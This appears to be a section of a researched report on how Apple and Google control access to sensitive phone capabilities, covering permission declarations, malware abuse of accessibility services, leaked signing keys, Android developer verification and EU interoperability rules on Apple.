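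But a penalty that disrupts so much innocent work is hard to keep in place, and the holder knows this. If Facebook had needed a separate grant for each app, Apple could have stopped the research app permanently without affecting the staff shuttle app. Similarly, Uber's entitlement was easy to end because it covered one function of one app, and by then nothing depended on it.

### How quickly access returned

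Facebook regained its access the day after Apple revoked it, and Google regained its access within hours. Meyer (2019), in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*, found no public explanation of why Apple restored access. The most likely reason is that the offending apps were gone, which ended the breach. That June, Apple told TechCrunch that both companies were complying with its rules.

Their size may also have helped. Apple's customers expect Facebook, Gmail and Google Maps to work on an iPhone, and Google pays Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine in its browser. While Facebook's apps were still down, Apple said it was working with Google to restore its certificates "very quickly". 9to5Google noted the difference in tone and mentioned those payments. But Google had apologised, and its app seems to have collected less data, so the payments may not be why its outage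 was shorter.

These cases don't show whether a small developer would have regained access as quickly. A fair comparison would require a small company that broke the same rule, withdrew the app and asked for its certificate back. Newton Mail and the makers of screen-time apps are poor substitutes because none of them reported losing a certificate for misconduct. Their delays show that Apple can be slow with small companies, but don't establish that it punishes them for longer.

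Apple now admits only organisations with at least 100 employees to its enterprise programme. Applicants must have systems that restrict downloads to employees, and must pass an interview and a "continuous evaluation process", according to Miami University's *Apple Developer Enterprise Program License*. When a membership is about to expire, Apple also asks the Account Holder about the organisation, its software and how it distributes its apps. These questions give Apple a regular chance to reconsider a grant, which seems to have been missing for Uber's entitlement. Apple would catch a company in Facebook's position only if the company answered honestly or Apple checked the answers against the phones running the apps.

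## How Google Play decides which apps may read texts, call logs and files

Google Play lets an app read a phone's texts, its call log or all its files only if the app's main purpose depends on that access. The developer must declare the purpose, and Google's reviewers check it against the app and its public description. Google announced the restrictions on texts and call logs in October 2018. It now applies similar tests to files and photos, and will extend them to contacts in January 2027.

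### The core-function test

Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* defines an app's core functionality, or main purpose, as the feature or set of features without which the app is "broken" or unusable. The developer must also promote those features prominently in the app's store description. A feature that is merely useful doesn't count. For example, a shopping app might read texts to fill in a login code, but people could still shop if they typed the code themselves.

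A similar default-app rule covers call logs, which normally only the phone's default calling app or assistant may read. Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* requires a default app to do its job properly, so a default texting app must be able to send texts. A default app must also have a privacy policy and ask to become the default before it asks for access to texts or call logs. This makes secret data collection harder, because people are likely to notice that a different app is handling their texts.

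Some apps need texts for their main purpose but have no reason to replace the user's texting app. Google keeps a list of exceptions for them, which in November 2024 included backup, spam blocking, syncing with a watch or laptop, automation, and budgeting apps that read messages from banks. The 2026 policy still refers to such a list. An app qualifies only if there is no other way to provide its core function. Some exceptions are narrow. For example, an emergency-alert app may send texts but not read them. An app that blocks fraudulent texts must already have a record of protecting users, shown in sources such as industry tests. This requirement favours established companies.

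The same page lists uses that Google refuses, including call recording, predictive keyboards, family location and market research. For some common tasks, developers can use a narrower tool instead. SMS Retriever lets an app pick up its own verification code without permission to read texts. To send an invitation, an app can open the user's texting app with the message already written.

Google's *Use of all files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* allows access to all files for file managers, backup apps, virus scanners and a few other types of app, but not for apps that only need photos or files the user picks one at a time. Google may make an exception if using tools with narrower access would badly damage an app's critical features.

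Google increasingly prefers tools called pickers, which give an app only the items the user selects. An app that wants all of a user's photos must already explain why the photo picker isn't enough. Apps built for Android 17 or later that want all of a user's contacts will have to give a similar explanation from 27 January 2027, three months later than Google first planned.

### The declaration form

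Google Play shows developers the Permissions Declaration Form when they upload a version of an app that requests a restricted permission. Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes the steps. The developer ticks the app's core functions on a list of supported uses, adds any instructions the reviewer needs and links to a video of the app in use. If people must sign in to use the app, the developer also supplies a test account. Finally, the developer confirms that the answers are accurate and agrees to the terms for using the permission.

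Google blocks every change to the app's entry in the store, even a new price, until the developer files the form or removes the permission. If the developer files the form, the review can take several weeks, and the new version can't go out until it ends. A developer with an urgent fix can remove the permission and publish within hours, but users then lose any feature that depends on it.

Google may remove an app that fails the test or has no declaration. It may suspend the app or close the developer's account for deceptive or undeclared uses. A developer who changes how an app uses the permission must file a new declaration. Google calls its exceptions temporary, but the published rules set no date by which an unchanged app must justify its access again. Apple's system had a similar gap, and Uber kept its screen-recording entitlement for years.

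### A backup app and a flashlight app

SyncTech explains in *Which permissions does the app request and why?* that its app, which backs up texts and call logs, reads texts to save them and writes texts to restore them. The app doesn't request permission to send texts, but it must be able to receive them because it temporarily becomes the phone's default texting app during a restore.

Suppose that the developer of a flashlight app also wants to read texts, perhaps to sell what they contain. The two apps would fare very differently on the form:

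| Part of the form | SMS backup app | Flashlight app |
|---|---|---|
| Core function | Ticks backup and restore | Finds no use that fits a flashlight |
| Instructions for the reviewer | Save some texts, delete one and restore it | Switch on the light |
| Video | Shows the app saving and restoring texts | Shows nothing that needs texts |
| Confirmation | Can truthfully agree to the terms | Must lie to keep the permission |

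The flashlight's developer could tick "backup" anyway, but a reviewer would open the app and find no backup feature. The store description would also reveal the mismatch, and Google has rejected apps because their descriptions didn't match their declared use. Adding a real backup feature wouldn't help, since the flashlight would work just as well without it. The developer would have to build a backup app and advertise it as one, and then users would at least know that it reads their texts.

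The form is much weaker against a backup app that works as advertised but secretly sells the texts. Its developer could give the same answers as SyncTech and submit the same kind of video. Google forbids the sale, but a reviewer who watches the app restore a message can't see what the developer does with the copy.

### How Google introduced the rules in 2018 and 2019

On 8 October 2018, Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced that only a phone's default calling and texting apps would be able to read call logs and texts. Google would begin enforcing the rule 90 days later, on 6 January 2019. It emailed developers whose apps already used these permissions and told them to remove the permissions or file a declaration.

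Google allowed a few exceptions from early on, but some popular apps didn't fit them. Tasker lets people automate their phones, including what happens when a call or text arrives. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon*, Google told Tasker's developer that this kind of automation was ineligible. EasyJoin Pro lets people handle their phone's texts and calls from another device. Google allowed access for companion apps for other devices, but decided that EasyJoin's core function didn't need it, even though the feature was one reason people bought the Pro version.

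Google then added automation apps to its list of exceptions, and by 4 January 2019 it had approved Tasker. Another app by the same developer was still under review.

On 14 January, Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, announced that Google would spend the next few weeks removing apps whose developers had not filed the form. Those who had filed it got until 9 March to comply or win approval. Tens of thousands of developers had already filed or changed their apps. Bankhead wrote that Google applied the same criteria to dozens of its own apps, and listed what reviewers considered:

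- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs the data
- how much the feature benefits users
- how important the permission is to the app's core function
- the risk if every app with this use had access
- whether a narrower tool would do.

Google judges risk for a whole type of app, so an honest developer can lose access because too many others might abuse it. This may be why Google refuses call recorders. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* reported that ACR Call Recorder would lose a feature that used the call log to label each recording with the right phone number. Cerberus, an anti-theft app, would no longer be able to use text messages to find a lost phone that had no internet connection.

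Google could remove even an app on the exceptions list. SlashGear's *Popular Titanium Backup Android App Gets Booted From Google Play Store* reported that Google had removed a backup app whose developer said it no longer needed the permissions. The developer said the form was still on Google's website, which left the app in breach of the rules.

In *Improving the update process with your feedback*, published in April, Google vice-president Samat (2019) acknowledged many of the complaints. Developers had found the form unclear and the appeals slow, and some believed that no human had read their requests. Samat replied that people reviewed every sensitive decision. He said Google would write more detailed refusals and hire more staff to speed up appeals.

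### What the 98% figure measures

Samat also reported that the number of apps with access to texts and call logs had fallen by more than 98%. The vast majority had switched to an alternative or given up a minor feature. Ahn (2020) repeated the figure in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* and added that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core function.

If Samat's account is right, most of these apps had far more access than they needed. That is a risk even when the developer is honest, because an attacker who breaks into the app or the developer's servers may be able to take any texts the app has collected.

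But the figure is only a count of apps, so an abandoned game with ten users adds as much to it as a texting app with a hundred million. An app that stole login codes also adds as much as one that read texts to save its users typing. And a thief who lost access to texts could switch to another method, such as abusing the accessibility functions that let an app read the screen. To show that the policy reduced harm, Google would need something like the number of login codes stolen through Play apps before and after the policy took effect.

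The 2% also does not show that Google chose well. Google decided which apps needed the data, so Ahn's statement mostly means that Google had applied its own test. Some of the fall also hurt users. Samat conceded that the policy had ended features "that many users found valuable".

### Nextcloud, September 2024 to May 2025

Nextcloud is a German company whose software lets people and organisations store files on servers they control, instead of with a service such as Google Drive. Its Android app could use the all-files permission to automatically upload new files of any type from a phone. Nextcloud said in one passage that the app had had such access since 2011, and in another that it had had it since 2016. Both dates must refer to an older form of access, because the present permission arrived only with Android 11.

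In September 2024, Google refused an update to the app and told Nextcloud to remove the permission or use a narrower tool. Nextcloud says it appealed several times and received only stock replies and links to documentation. It eventually gave in so that it could send bug fixes to its users. From then on, the Google Play version could automatically upload only photos and videos. The German technology news site heise reported in *Nextcloud developers* that about 800,000 people used the app.

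Nextcloud complained publicly in May 2025, and the technology site The Register covered the dispute on 13 May. On 15 May, Google contacted Nextcloud and offered to restore the permission.

Nextcloud argued that neither of the tools Google suggested would work for its app. MediaStore handles only media such as photos and videos, and the Storage Access Framework was, in Nextcloud's view, meant for sharing Nextcloud's files with other apps. Nextcloud also said that Google's own apps and those of several large companies still had the permission, and accused Google of using security as an excuse to weaken a competitor. Nextcloud's case has some support in Google's published rules, which as of June 2026 allow all-files access for backup apps that need to reach several folders automatically. This is close to what Nextcloud's app did.

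Google cited security to Nextcloud but didn't answer heise's questions, so its reasoning is less clear. The permission is very broad, and a reviewer should ask whether a narrower one would do. Nextcloud's account of the Storage Access Framework also seems incomplete, because Google recommends the framework for opening files elsewhere on the phone. But that recommendation is mainly for files the user selects, which doesn't suit automatic uploads.

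A user on Nextcloud's forum defended Google's decision better than Google did. The user pointed out that people could still upload any file by hand, and that automatic upload had begun as a way to back up photos. A reviewer could therefore reasonably have decided that the app still worked without the permission. The user also believed that Google Drive's app had never offered automatic upload of every file type. If so, Google wasn't protecting a matching feature of its own, though it could still have gained from a weaker rival.

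heise's *Google gives in* found no explanation for either the refusal or the reversal. The timing strongly suggests that publicity mattered: Nextcloud's appeals had failed for months, and Google changed its mind two days after The Register's article. FOSS Force's *Google Caves on Nextcloud App Permissions* (2025) drew the same conclusion. Before the reversal, It's FOSS's *Google is Gatekeeping Nextcloud by Limiting Core Functionality* had predicted that Google would pay little attention unless the story "blows up everywhere". Google may have yielded to embarrassment, or the coverage may have brought the case to somebody who understood the app. In both cases the ordinary appeals process had failed.

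Throughout the dispute, Nextcloud offered a version with full access on F-Droid, a separate store for open-source apps. It could do this because Google enforces the purpose test in its store, not on the phone. An iPhone checks restricted entitlements itself, but an Android phone can give all-files access to an app that Google Play has rejected, if the user agrees. Nextcloud didn't think this would help most of its users, who were unlikely to look for another store.

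### How well the method works

The purpose test works best when an app requests access unrelated to what the app is for. The store description helps because the developer writes it for customers as well as for Google. A developer who hides the real purpose from customers can't use the description to justify the request, but revealing it may drive customers away. Apple and Anthropic ask for private explanations, which lack this check.

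The test is much less reliable for apps that do many things, because the answer depends on how broadly the reviewer describes the app. A reviewer who describes Tasker as an app for automating a phone would count responding to texts as part of its purpose, while one who treats each automation as a separate feature would find none of them essential. XDA Developers noted that some developers might have to move their texting features into a separate app, where the same features would count as core. Users would gain little privacy from this, since anyone who wanted the features would still have to let an app read their texts.

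Publicity can help a refused developer, but it doesn't guarantee success. Tasker and Nextcloud won after press coverage, while ACR Call Recorder and Cerberus were covered and still lost features. The winners also had a good argument under the rules, or under rules that Google was willing to change. The public cases don't show how many little-known developers had an equally good argument and gave up. Samat wrote that more than 99% of Google's account suspensions were correct, but gave no such figure for refused permissions. A count of appeals and their results, broken down by app size, would show whether small developers do worse.

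## How Android's most powerful permissions were abused

Accessibility services let an Android app read the screen and press buttons in other apps, and thieves have used them to empty bank accounts. In late 2022, Google disclosed that criminals had signed malware with phone makers' keys, which could give the malware control of much of the phone. Google's newest measure against malicious apps is to check the identity of developers, including those who never use its store. The checks began in four countries in September 2026.

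### Why banking malware wants accessibility services

A blind person can operate a phone with a screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen and presses the buttons the person chooses. The screen reader therefore has to read and control other apps. Android normally keeps apps apart, but it makes an exception for accessibility services, such as screen readers, that the user has switched on in the settings.

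Malware with the same access can wait until the victim opens a banking app, then record the password or cover the app with a fake login page. It can read login codes as they appear on the screen, even without permission to read texts. Some malware transfers money from the victim's own phone, which looks less suspicious to a bank than a login from a new device. Malware can also press "Allow" when Android asks about further permissions, so a user who grants this one permission may lose the protection of most of the others. If the victim tries to remove the malware, it can close the settings page.

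The Dutch security company ThreatFabric documented a campaign of this kind in February 2024. Since the previous November, criminals had been using Google Play to spread Anatsa, a program that steals from bank accounts. They published five droppers, apps that look harmless and later fetch the malware. The droppers had more than 100,000 installs in total, though that figure doesn't show how many people lost money. The campaign extended Anatsa's activity to Slovakia, Slovenia and Czechia.

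One dropper was a phone cleaner. Its makers claimed, plausibly, that it needed accessibility services to put battery-draining apps to sleep. The first version was harmless, but about a week later an update added code that could follow instructions from the criminals' server to press buttons. The code was written for Samsung phones, so a reviewer testing the update on another make might have missed it. Google removed the apps after the campaign came to light.

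### Google's responses and their cost to honest apps

Google had tried a much stricter rule years earlier. In November 2017, it emailed developers whose apps used accessibility services and gave them 30 days to explain how that use helped people with disabilities. Otherwise, they had to stop using the services or risk having their apps removed from the store.

Many of these apps had nothing to do with disability. Password managers such as LastPass used the services to fill in passwords inside other apps, and Tasker used them to detect which app was open. Android 8, released that August, gave password managers a separate tool for filling in passwords, but most phones didn't run it yet. Other apps had no replacement for the services. In December, Google paused the deadline while it considered "responsible and innovative" uses, and it never carried out the mass removal.

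The threat failed because Google judged apps by their intended users, when the danger depended on what an app did with the access. Judging by intended users could not reliably separate a password manager, which nearly everyone can use, from a fake screen reader that is dangerous to nearly everyone.

Google later chose to require disclosure. An app whose main purpose is to support disabled people may now label itself an accessibility tool. Any other app must file a declaration like the one for reading text messages, explain in the app what data it will use, and get the user's agreement.

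Developers have an incentive to claim the label because it exempts an app from the special disclosure and consent rules. Google therefore forbids apps that don't qualify from using it.

Some uses are off limits even with the user's agreement. An app may not use accessibility services to bypass Android's security controls or, with exceptions for parents and employers, to stop someone from uninstalling an app. It also may not use them to plan and carry out actions on its own, which appears to rule out AI agents that operate a phone this way.

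Another ban covers recording phone calls. When it took effect in May 2022, the caller-identification app Truecaller dropped its recording feature. Preinstalled calling apps could still record, because they didn't need accessibility services to access call audio. Independent developers thus lost a feature that phone makers and Google could still offer.

Store rules don't cover apps installed from elsewhere, so in Android 13, released in August 2022, Google added a limit to the phone itself. If someone installs an app from a web page or a message, Android blocks it from using accessibility services until the user lifts the restriction for that app. Apps from app stores are exempt. The restriction applies to a disabled user who downloads a screen reader from its maker's website as well as to the victim of a scam. ThreatFabric found that all the droppers in the Anatsa campaign could still get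 the malware past it.

### The leaked platform keys

Android reserves some permissions for the phone maker's own software. It grants them to any app signed with the maker's key, without a declaration or a pop-up, so anyone who obtains that key can get them.

Łukasz Siewierski, an engineer on Google's Android security team, found malware signed with such keys. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) says he filed a report on 11 November 2022, which Google published on 30 November. The report listed ten platform certificates, each of which identifies the holder of one key. 9to5Google traced some of them to Samsung, LG, the chip company MediaTek, and two smaller firms, Revoview and Szroco. Szroco makes tablets for Walmart.

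Android normally gives each app its own user ID, much as an office computer gives each employee an account, and an app can't open files that belong to another ID. But two apps with the same signature can request to share an ID. flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised* quotes Siewierski's explanation that the core of the system is itself an app, called "android", which the phone's maker signs with the platform key. This app runs under a highly privileged ID and has access to users' data. Malware signed with the same key can request to share that ID, and then has the same access as the core system.

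A thief with the key could also disguise malware as an update. Android accepts an update if its signature matches that of the installed app. Samsung had used its leaked key to sign its payment service, voice assistant, phone app and many others, according to a passage quoted in *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022). An attacker could have replaced any of them with a malicious version, but would still have had to get it onto the phone.

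The malware's signatures were genuine, unlike the forged entitlements of Psychic Paper, so a phone that checked them correctly would still have accepted it. To catch it, someone had to notice that an unauthorized party had the signing key.

### Why makers were slow to replace the keys

Google told the makers to replace the keys and to sign far fewer apps with them. Replacing a key is hard because the check that protects users from fake updates also blocks a real update signed with a new key. A newer signing method solves this by letting a developer use the old key to authorize the new one, but some makers still used an older method for their phones' built-in apps.

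The core system must also be signed with a new key, and a phone keeps trusting the old key until it receives that update. Makers have to prepare and test the update for each model, and many old phones no longer get updates. LG had left the phone business in 2021. The leaked keys were not the ones makers use to sign updates to the whole system, so makers could still send fixes that phones would accept as genuine.

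These difficulties don't fully excuse Samsung. According to iPhone in Canada's *Samsung’s Android App-Signing Security Key Leaks, Used to Sign Malware Apps*, the company said it had issued patches since 2016 and knew of no security incidents. That suggests it had known about the problem for about six years, yet it was still signing updates with the key in December 2022. 9to5Google found that VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, had received some of the malware as early as 2016.

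Google said that device makers had acted promptly, that its scanner Play Protect detected the malware, and that it had found no sign of the malware in Google Play. This makes widespread harm less likely, but a scanner recognises malware that somebody has already found, and anyone who has the key can still use it to sign more.

Samsung had made its position worse by using one key for so many apps, as Facebook had with its enterprise certificate. If Samsung had used the platform key only for the few apps that needed it, a leak would have been just as dangerous, but the key would have been easier to guard and replace.

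### Identity checks for Android developers

In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, even those they distributed only through their own websites. Forsythe (2025), in *Android developer verification*, described the kind of crime Google had in mind. A scammer in Southeast Asia phones someone, says their bank account is in danger, and talks them into installing a "verification app", which is malware that captures login codes from the phone's notifications. When Google blocks it, the scammer can publish another under a new name. Forsythe, who is responsible for Android app safety at Google, argued that having to use a real identity each time would make publishing replacements much more expensive.

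Google's *Android developer verification* requires developers to supply identity documents and then register each app's package name, the unique name Android uses to identify it. To prove ownership, developers upload a copy of the app signed with the private key. Organisations also need a verified website and a business number from Dun & Bradstreet, which can take up to 28 days to arrive.

Developers who don't want to do this have other options, though each reaches fewer people:

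| Route | Identity check and fee | Who can install the app |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | Identity documents and, outside Google Play, a $25 fee | Anyone, in the usual way |
| Limited account for students and hobbyists | No government ID or fee | People the developer invites, on up to 50 devices |
| No registration | None | People who have completed Google's "advanced flow" |
| A company's own store | None, because the company vets the app | Users of phones the company manages |

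The advanced flow is a one-time procedure for people who accept the risk of installing unregistered apps. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) explains how the procedure's steps are meant to interrupt a scam. The user switches on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, and restarts the phone, which cuts off a caller or anyone watching remotely. After a day's wait, the user confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Programmers who install apps from a computer with Android's development tools skip the wait.

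The checks took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. So far they cover seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. The worldwide rollout will start with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extend to every source of apps over several months, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). The rules apply to certified devices (those that come with Google's services) running Android 7 or later. F-Droid estimates that more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified, according to *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026).

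Google's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the first phase doesn't apply to apps people install directly, for example from a website, which is how the victim in Forsythe's example gets the malware. Whether bank fraud falls in the four countries this autumn would therefore be little evidence of how well verification works.

### What independent developers object to

The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms, hand over government ID, prove they hold their signing keys and list their apps. It argues that people bought Android phones on the understanding that they could run any software they chose. It also warns that Google will block unregistered apps with "no opt-out", but this is wrong as the rules stand, because the advanced flow lets users install them. The limited account also lets someone share an app with family and friends without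 showing ID.

F-Droid has called the plan an "existential threat". Volunteers write many of its apps, and F-Droid says it can't make them register with Google. It also doesn't want to register the apps itself, because that would mean claiming names that belong to their developers. Google has since published a guide to registering apps distributed through open-source stores, but someone still has to register each app.

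The change also weakens the alternative that F-Droid gave Nextcloud during its dispute with Google Play. Nextcloud is an established company and could easily verify its identity, but it would have to register with Google even to distribute its app through F-Droid. Google says it won't review the content of apps under this scheme, but it also says that verification will help it enforce safety policies and remove malicious networks, so registration gives it some power over apps it doesn't host.

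Some developers have good reason to stay anonymous, such as those whose apps might anger a government. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* says the company will handle official requests for information under the same legal process it already uses. That only partly answers the concern, because Google will now hold names it didn't have before. Developers who want to stay anonymous can still use a limited account or ask users to complete the advanced flow. Developers in countries under US sanctions have less choice, because Google can't legally verify them. However, Google won't run the checks on phones in countries under comprehensive sanctions.

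OSnews' *Google to introduce overly onerous hoops to prevent “sideloading”* accepts warnings and perhaps a restart, but describes the 24-hour wait as a way to discourage everyone. Google answers that scammers depend on urgency and that a day gives the victim time to think or ask for help. The wait will probably stop some scams, though a patient scammer can call back the next day. It is a small burden for an experienced user, who faces it once per phone, but a much larger one for an unregistered developer, who has to persuade every new user to go through it.

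Under the seven-day option, unregistered apps can't receive updates in the usual way after the seven days end, even updates that fix security flaws.

Google replies to all the critics that few people will notice the change. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registration takes under ten minutes, by Google's estimate, and that registered apps already account for over 99% of installs. But popular apps account for most installs, so the rest could still include a great many small apps, the ones the critics worry about.

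### Identity and intent

Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares developer verification to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Google confirms who a developer is but doesn't examine what the app does. Frey, a Google vice-president, supports the plan with the finding that apps from the open internet contained over 50 times more malware than those on Google Play. But Google Play both verifies developers and reviews their apps, so the figure can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

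Identity checks help most after someone has done harm. Google can link a malicious app to its developer's other apps and refuse that person a new account, and the police may have a name to investigate. The checks protect much less against a first offence, or against a criminal who borrows or buys someone else's identity. Google has required developers on its own store, Google Play, to verify themselves since 2023, but the Anatsa malware still returned there. In July 2025, ThreatFabric reported that a document reader on the store with about 50,000 downloads had begun delivering Anatsa about six weeks after the app's release.

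Knowing who a developer is doesn't guarantee that they will behave well. Apple knew who Facebook was when it issued the certificate that Facebook misused. A volunteer who won't send Google a passport, on the other hand, may have written a safe app. The ID checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run on security researchers have the same limit, since they establish who is asking for an exploit but not where that person will use it.

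Asking applicants about their purpose gets closer to their intent, but they will disclose only what they are willing to admit. The makers of the phone cleaner gave Google a plausible purpose, and their first version was consistent with it. A reviewer had little chance of catching them before the update. The useful evidence was that the update changed what the app did with access it already had.

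## Apple's power to refuse access and Europe's rules on it

Apple competes with many of the developers whose requests it judges. It sells a watch, headphones and a payment service, and these can use iPhone functions that other companies must ask to use. When Apple refuses a rival, it may be protecting users, its own sales or both, and the rival usually can't tell which.

### The contactless-payment chip

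iPhones use near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over a few centimetres, for payments at shop card terminals. Apple launched Apple Pay in 2014 and for almost ten years let no other app use the link to pay in shops. Banks could add their cards to Apple Pay, but they couldn't offer contactless payments through their own iPhone apps.

Apple charges banks for Apple Pay transactions. In a US lawsuit filed in 2022, banks and credit unions put the fee at 0.15% of each credit-card purchase and said Android wallets charged them nothing. In December 2026 an appeals court refused to hear an early appeal by Apple, so the banks and credit unions can continue to sue as a group, according to MacRumors' *Apple Lawsuits*. No court has yet decided whether Apple broke antitrust law.

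The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Apple in June 2020. It preliminarily concluded that Apple dominated the market for in-store payment apps on iPhones and had abused that position by shutting out rivals. Apple offered to change its conduct, and the Commission made the offer legally binding on 11 July 2024 without a final finding that Apple had broken the law.

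The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Apple opening access to 'tap and go' technology* (2024) sets out the terms. Apple must give other payment apps free access and use fair, published criteria to decide who qualifies. Users can make a rival app their default, so that it opens when they hold a locked phone near a terminal. Developers can challenge a refusal before an independent reviewer. Apple had wanted each developer to have a payment licence or an agreement with a licensed company, but it dropped this condition after the Commission consulted other businesses.

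The commitments last ten years. A trustee appointed by Apple reports to the Commission on whether the company is keeping them. If Apple breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove an abuse of dominance.

The free access covers developers based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and users whose Apple accounts are registered there. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Apple loosens its grip on iPhone payments to end EU antitrust case* that iPhone users elsewhere gained nothing. A month later, Apple announced paid access in seven other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Developers there must sign a commercial agreement, obtain an entitlement and pay fees, which Apple did not publish.

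Apple's offer to developers in Europe differs technically from its offer elsewhere. Apple Pay keeps card details in the secure element, a tamper-resistant part of the phone. Developers who pay for access outside Europe can use the secure element too. In Europe, rival apps use Host Card Emulation, which handles the details in software without using the secure element. Android has supported this method since 2013.

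It is hard to believe that security required Apple to keep every rival out. Apple could have offered the software method years earlier if the secure element was too sensitive to share, and it now shares the secure element with companies that pay a fee. Part of the fee may cover checking those companies. But Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in 2022 that the Commission's investigation had found no evidence that opening the chip would increase security risk.

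### Zoom's camera and remote-desktop apps

Apple sometimes gives one outside company a function that the company's competitors can't request. Until 2021, most video-call apps on an iPad lost the camera when the user opened a second app beside them, but Zoom's app kept it. In May 2021 the developer Jeremy Provost reported that Zoom had an entitlement for this, which Apple had not documented and which other developers had no public way to request. Apple later opened the entitlement to requests, and in 2022 it gave developers a general tool that works on newer iPads without the entitlement.

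Zoom's entitlement mainly harmed competition. Unlike Uber's screen-recording entitlement, it posed little obvious danger, because users had already let the app use the camera and could see that they were in a call.

In August 2024, test versions of Apple's next Mac operating system asked users every week to confirm that an app could still record the screen. After complaints, Apple made the reminder monthly. The reminder can expose spyware, but it can also lock out people who use remote-desktop apps to control an unattended Mac from another computer, since nobody is there to click "Allow". Apple had an entitlement that let apps avoid the reminder, but it was meant only for remote-desktop apps, and some of their developers said Apple hadn't answered their requests. Makers of screenshot tools didn't qualify, although Apple's own screenshot tool showed no reminder.

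Apple also uses entitlements to control how developers avoid its fees. An app may need one to send customers to the developer's own website to pay. In 2026, a developer reported on Apple's developer forums that support staff had confirmed this grant months after the request, but that Apple's tools still wouldn't include the entitlement in the app, so it couldn't send customers to the website. The fault may be an ordinary mismatch between Apple's records, but Apple has less reason to fix it quickly when a delay keeps payments in its own system.

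### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Commission spent four years on the payment chip alone. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on large platforms, is meant to avoid such case-by-case investigations by setting obligations in advance. It applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission designated Apple in September 2023 for the App Store, the iPhone operating system (iOS) and the Safari browser, and Apple's obligations took effect on 7 March 2024.

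Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the features its own products use, so that another company's watch or app can work with the iPhone. Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but only if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Apple therefore has to justify a restriction under Article 6(7), whereas a developer who wants an ordinary entitlement has to persuade Apple to grant it.

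Apple first responded with a request form. *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that developers couldn't see which features they might ask for and had no guarantee of an answer. On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying what Apple had to do.

One covers nine functions used by devices such as watches and headphones. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) describes what Apple had kept for itself, and the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the deadlines. Six of the functions show the range:

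| Function | What only Apple's products could do | Last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Show images and offer replies on a watch | 1 June 2026 |
| Pairing | Start connecting when brought near an iPhone | 1 June 2026 |
| Saved Wi-Fi networks | Join networks the iPhone already knows | 1 June 2026 |
| Background activity | Keep a watch updated without interruption | End of 2026 |
| File transfer | Send files nearby with all of AirDrop's features | End of 2026 |
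| Audio switching | Move headphones from a computer to a ringing iPhone | 1 June 2027 |

The other three are playing video on a television, fast direct Wi-Fi connections, and NFC for devices such as payment rings. Apple must make other companies' products work as well as its own, without extra steps for the user, and must offer those products any improvement as soon as its own get it. heise online's *DMA* reports that Apple met the first deadlines in December 2025.

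The second decision covers requests for any other feature of an iPhone or iPad. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to produce a plan. It must then finish development within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on the difficulty, and release the result within 24 months. Apple must give a rejected developer its reasons, and the developer has 15 working days to ask an internal board to review them. The board has 30 working days to answer. After that, the developer can take the dispute to an independent conciliator, and Apple pays if the developer's company is small or medium-sized. The conciliator's recommendation binds Apple only if both sides accept it.

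In an ordinary entitlement request, a developer may have to describe an unreleased product to Apple, which could copy it. The Commission therefore requires Apple to keep this confidential information from the teams that make its own devices and services.

### How Apple has handled the requests

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for open software, reported that none of 56 formal requests on Apple's public tracker had led to a solution by 22 March 2026 (FSFE, 2026). The tracker shows only requests that developers chose to make public. The new process had been running for ten months, so a project with a 12- or 18-month deadline could still have been on schedule. The number of rejections is more informative than the lack of solutions, especially where Apple decided that the law didn't cover a request at all.

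Apple has rejected many requests on that ground, or because they would require it to build something new (Crofts, 2026, *Apple tells EU Commission it can’t get iPhone interoperability*). Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish bank Santander were among the companies that asked for access, and Apple rejected a request from the Commission's own IT service. Some of these refusals may be right, since Article 6(7) entitles rivals only to features that Apple's products use. But Apple makes the first decision on whether a request qualifies, and a small developer may give up before reaching a conciliator.

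The two decisions carry no fines. The Commission could fine Apple only after opening a separate case and finding that the company had broken the law. The Commission has since issued a similar decision on how rival AI services can work with Google's Android.

### Apple's objections and the court cases

According to MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024), Apple warned in December 2024 that companies could "weaponize" the EU's interoperability rules to reach sensitive data. Apple singled out Meta, Facebook's owner, which had made 15 requests, and said that granting them all could let Meta read people's messages and emails and see whom they called. Meta replied that Apple invokes privacy whenever someone challenges its treatment of competitors.

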